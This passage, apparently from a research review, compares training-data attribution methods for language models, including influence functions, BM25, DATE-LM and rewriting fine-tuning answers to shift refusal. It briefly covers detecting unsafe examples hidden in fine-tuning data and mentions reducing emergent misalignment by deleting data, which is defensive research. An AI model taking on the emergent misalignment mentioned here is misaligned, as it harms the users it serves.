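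Outside such a test, users don't have a matching wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, "there" and "which", but much worse for "anymore" and the pronouns. The study also traced one kind of irrelevant result to the common practice of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. For Wikipedia facts, 22% of K-FAC's top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

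### Why keyword search often wins

*Under the Influence* also compared the influence methods with BM25. BM25 found the pronoun sentences with 100% precision, probably because the two test sentences differ by one word, such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on "which" and did worse on the rest, including facts. It did worse on facts partly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searches for "France" alone. It did much better when given only the correct sentence.

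BM25 has performed best in most other comparisons on facts. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know, and BM25 found the supporting examples better than TracIn or a search by embeddings. Chang and colleagues got a similar result with TrackStar, as did Yu and colleagues with the invented facts of CATT. In these tests, a passage counts as correct if it states the fact. Such a passage usually contains the same names as the question, and BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Gradient methods don't match words directly, and their signal is weak for facts the model already knows well.

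Defenders of influence functions reply that stating a fact differs from causing an answer. If 50 pages state a fact, removing one may not change the answer, although all 50 support it. Chang and colleagues' one-step training test supports this reply, because TrackStar's passages had more effect than BM25's.

This reply is sound, but it can also be used to defend a method that fails. A top-ranked passage that doesn't state the fact may be a hidden cause or an error, and only retraining can show which. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, retraining without the passages chosen by the paper's gradient-based method did more damage than retraining without those chosen by BM25. The facts in CATT were invented, however, so hidden causes can't explain the failures there.

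### DATE-LM and practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives for choosing training data, filtering out unsafe examples and tracing facts.

To test data selection for pretraining, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 200 more steps on the chosen web text and averaged its accuracy on seven benchmarks. From the later of two checkpoints, accuracy was 49.8% with random text, 50.3% with either gradient similarity or BM25, and 50.6% with a classifier that rates how educational a text is. Gradient similarity took an estimated 11 times as much computation as training on random text, and the classifier 1.07 times. The differences in accuracy are small, and the comparison favors the selection methods because their scores come from the best setting for how much randomness to add to the selection. Some settings did worse than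 random text.

For fine-tuning, they selected data for three target tasks. In the original LESS paper, training on data selected by LESS often beat training on all the data, but here LESS did slightly worse than the average of three random selections on each task. Selecting data by a weighted similarity of the model's internal states did better than random selection on two tasks and equally well on the third.

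In the safety task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples were hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added examples in which the model safely refuses a harmful request. In the factual task, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that keyword matching would no longer identify those documents. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. The safety columns combine precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, and the last column shows the share of supporting documents found in the top 50.

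| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples among safe refusals | Supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |
| BM25 | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |

The attribution methods confused refusals with the harmful answers they resemble, while WildGuard was hardly affected. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining did make the model safer. For a harm that a classifier already recognises, the classifier is the better choice, but attribution may help with a behaviour that has no classifier.

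On facts, BM25 lost its advantage once the names no longer matched. Gradient similarity found twice as many supporting documents as BM25, but comparing the model's internal states did just as well on this model. On two smaller models, gradient similarity outperformed both other methods.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Even if a ranking finds relevant examples, deleting them may not change the model much. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected the top and bottom 2.5% of examples. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Every run used the same data order, and they made the same changes to randomly chosen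 examples for comparison.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment on refusing harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's score on HarmBench, a set of such requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

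| Change | Examples scored as supporting refusal | Examples scored as opposing refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite answers to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

If the influence scores were right, doubling the weight of examples that support refusal should have made the model safer, but it lowered the safety score, while doubling the weight of examples that oppose refusal raised it. The benefit of selecting examples by influence also depended on the benchmark. On another set of harmful requests, discouraging refusal in random examples lowered the safety score from 0.792 to 0.346, and discouraging it in the examples scored as supporting refusal lowered it only slightly further, to 0.334. Encouraging refusal also made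 the model refuse more harmless requests.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to change the data, even when deletion does little. This helps developers, but it doesn't show that the scores measure cause. An influence score predicts the effect of giving an example's original answer more or less weight, whereas rewriting replaces that answer. A question about something unknowable is a natural place to teach a model to say "I don't know", regardless of what the original answer contributed.

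Deletion worked for Kowal and colleagues, who reduced emergent misalignment by removing high-scoring examples, but half of their fine-tuning data was bad. Deletion probably works best when a behaviour comes from a distinct part of the data, and less well when many ordinary examples each contribute a little.

### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods that need little compute would be more useful if they agreed with those that need a lot. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets, with 1,000 documents for each. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that use the same kind of information, but little between methods that use different kinds. This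 pattern held across models.

The study also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only when one used shared words and the other used embeddings. Gradient methods with and without a Hessian predicted each other well, although their rankings had almost no correlation on average. The researchers infer that methods with low correlation may still be interchangeable.

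That conclusion is doubtful. The test fits the prediction separately for each test input, and the fit can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero probably means that the two methods rank documents similarly in some cases and in reverse in others. A user who replaced one with the other wouldn't know which case applied. The study's safer advice is that a method used to shortlist documents for a more compute-intensive one should be of the same kind. Searching by shared words first, for example, may discard the documents that a gradient method would have ranked highest.

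### Judging attribution by its value for pretraining

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* proposes a different standard. Researchers should use attribution to find which properties make documents useful, then turn those properties into rules for choosing new data. They should compare these rules with ones that need less compute to produce, giving both approaches the same total compute and counting what attribution uses. The paper reports no new experiments, but it says its argument would be wrong if rules derived from attribution failed to beat simple classifiers or perplexity filters on a new corpus.

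One argument for this standard is that past influence and future value can differ. A document that taught a model basic arithmetic may add nothing now, while a harder text that was useless early on may have become valuable. The paper also separates claims that need different evidence. For example, showing that a change to the data helps doesn't show that the explanation behind it was correct. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity with token penalties, but they chose and tested the tokens within the same corpus. Nobody has shown that the approach transfers to another corpus, or that it beats a lightweight toxicity classifier after accounting for the compute EK-FAC needs.

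Some existing results would look different if all the computation were counted. Baniecki and colleagues' search over 288 domains took three times as much computation as training the final 1-billion-parameter model, so a fair baseline could train with four times the computation. The DATE-LM results also favour a classifier that needs little computation, although they test rankings for one training run and not the reusable rules that the paper discusses.

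The standard suits developers who are deciding what to train on next, but not someone who wants to trace a false statement to its source or pay the people whose work a model learned from. Those tasks require knowing what the data has already contributed, even if it would add nothing to the next model.
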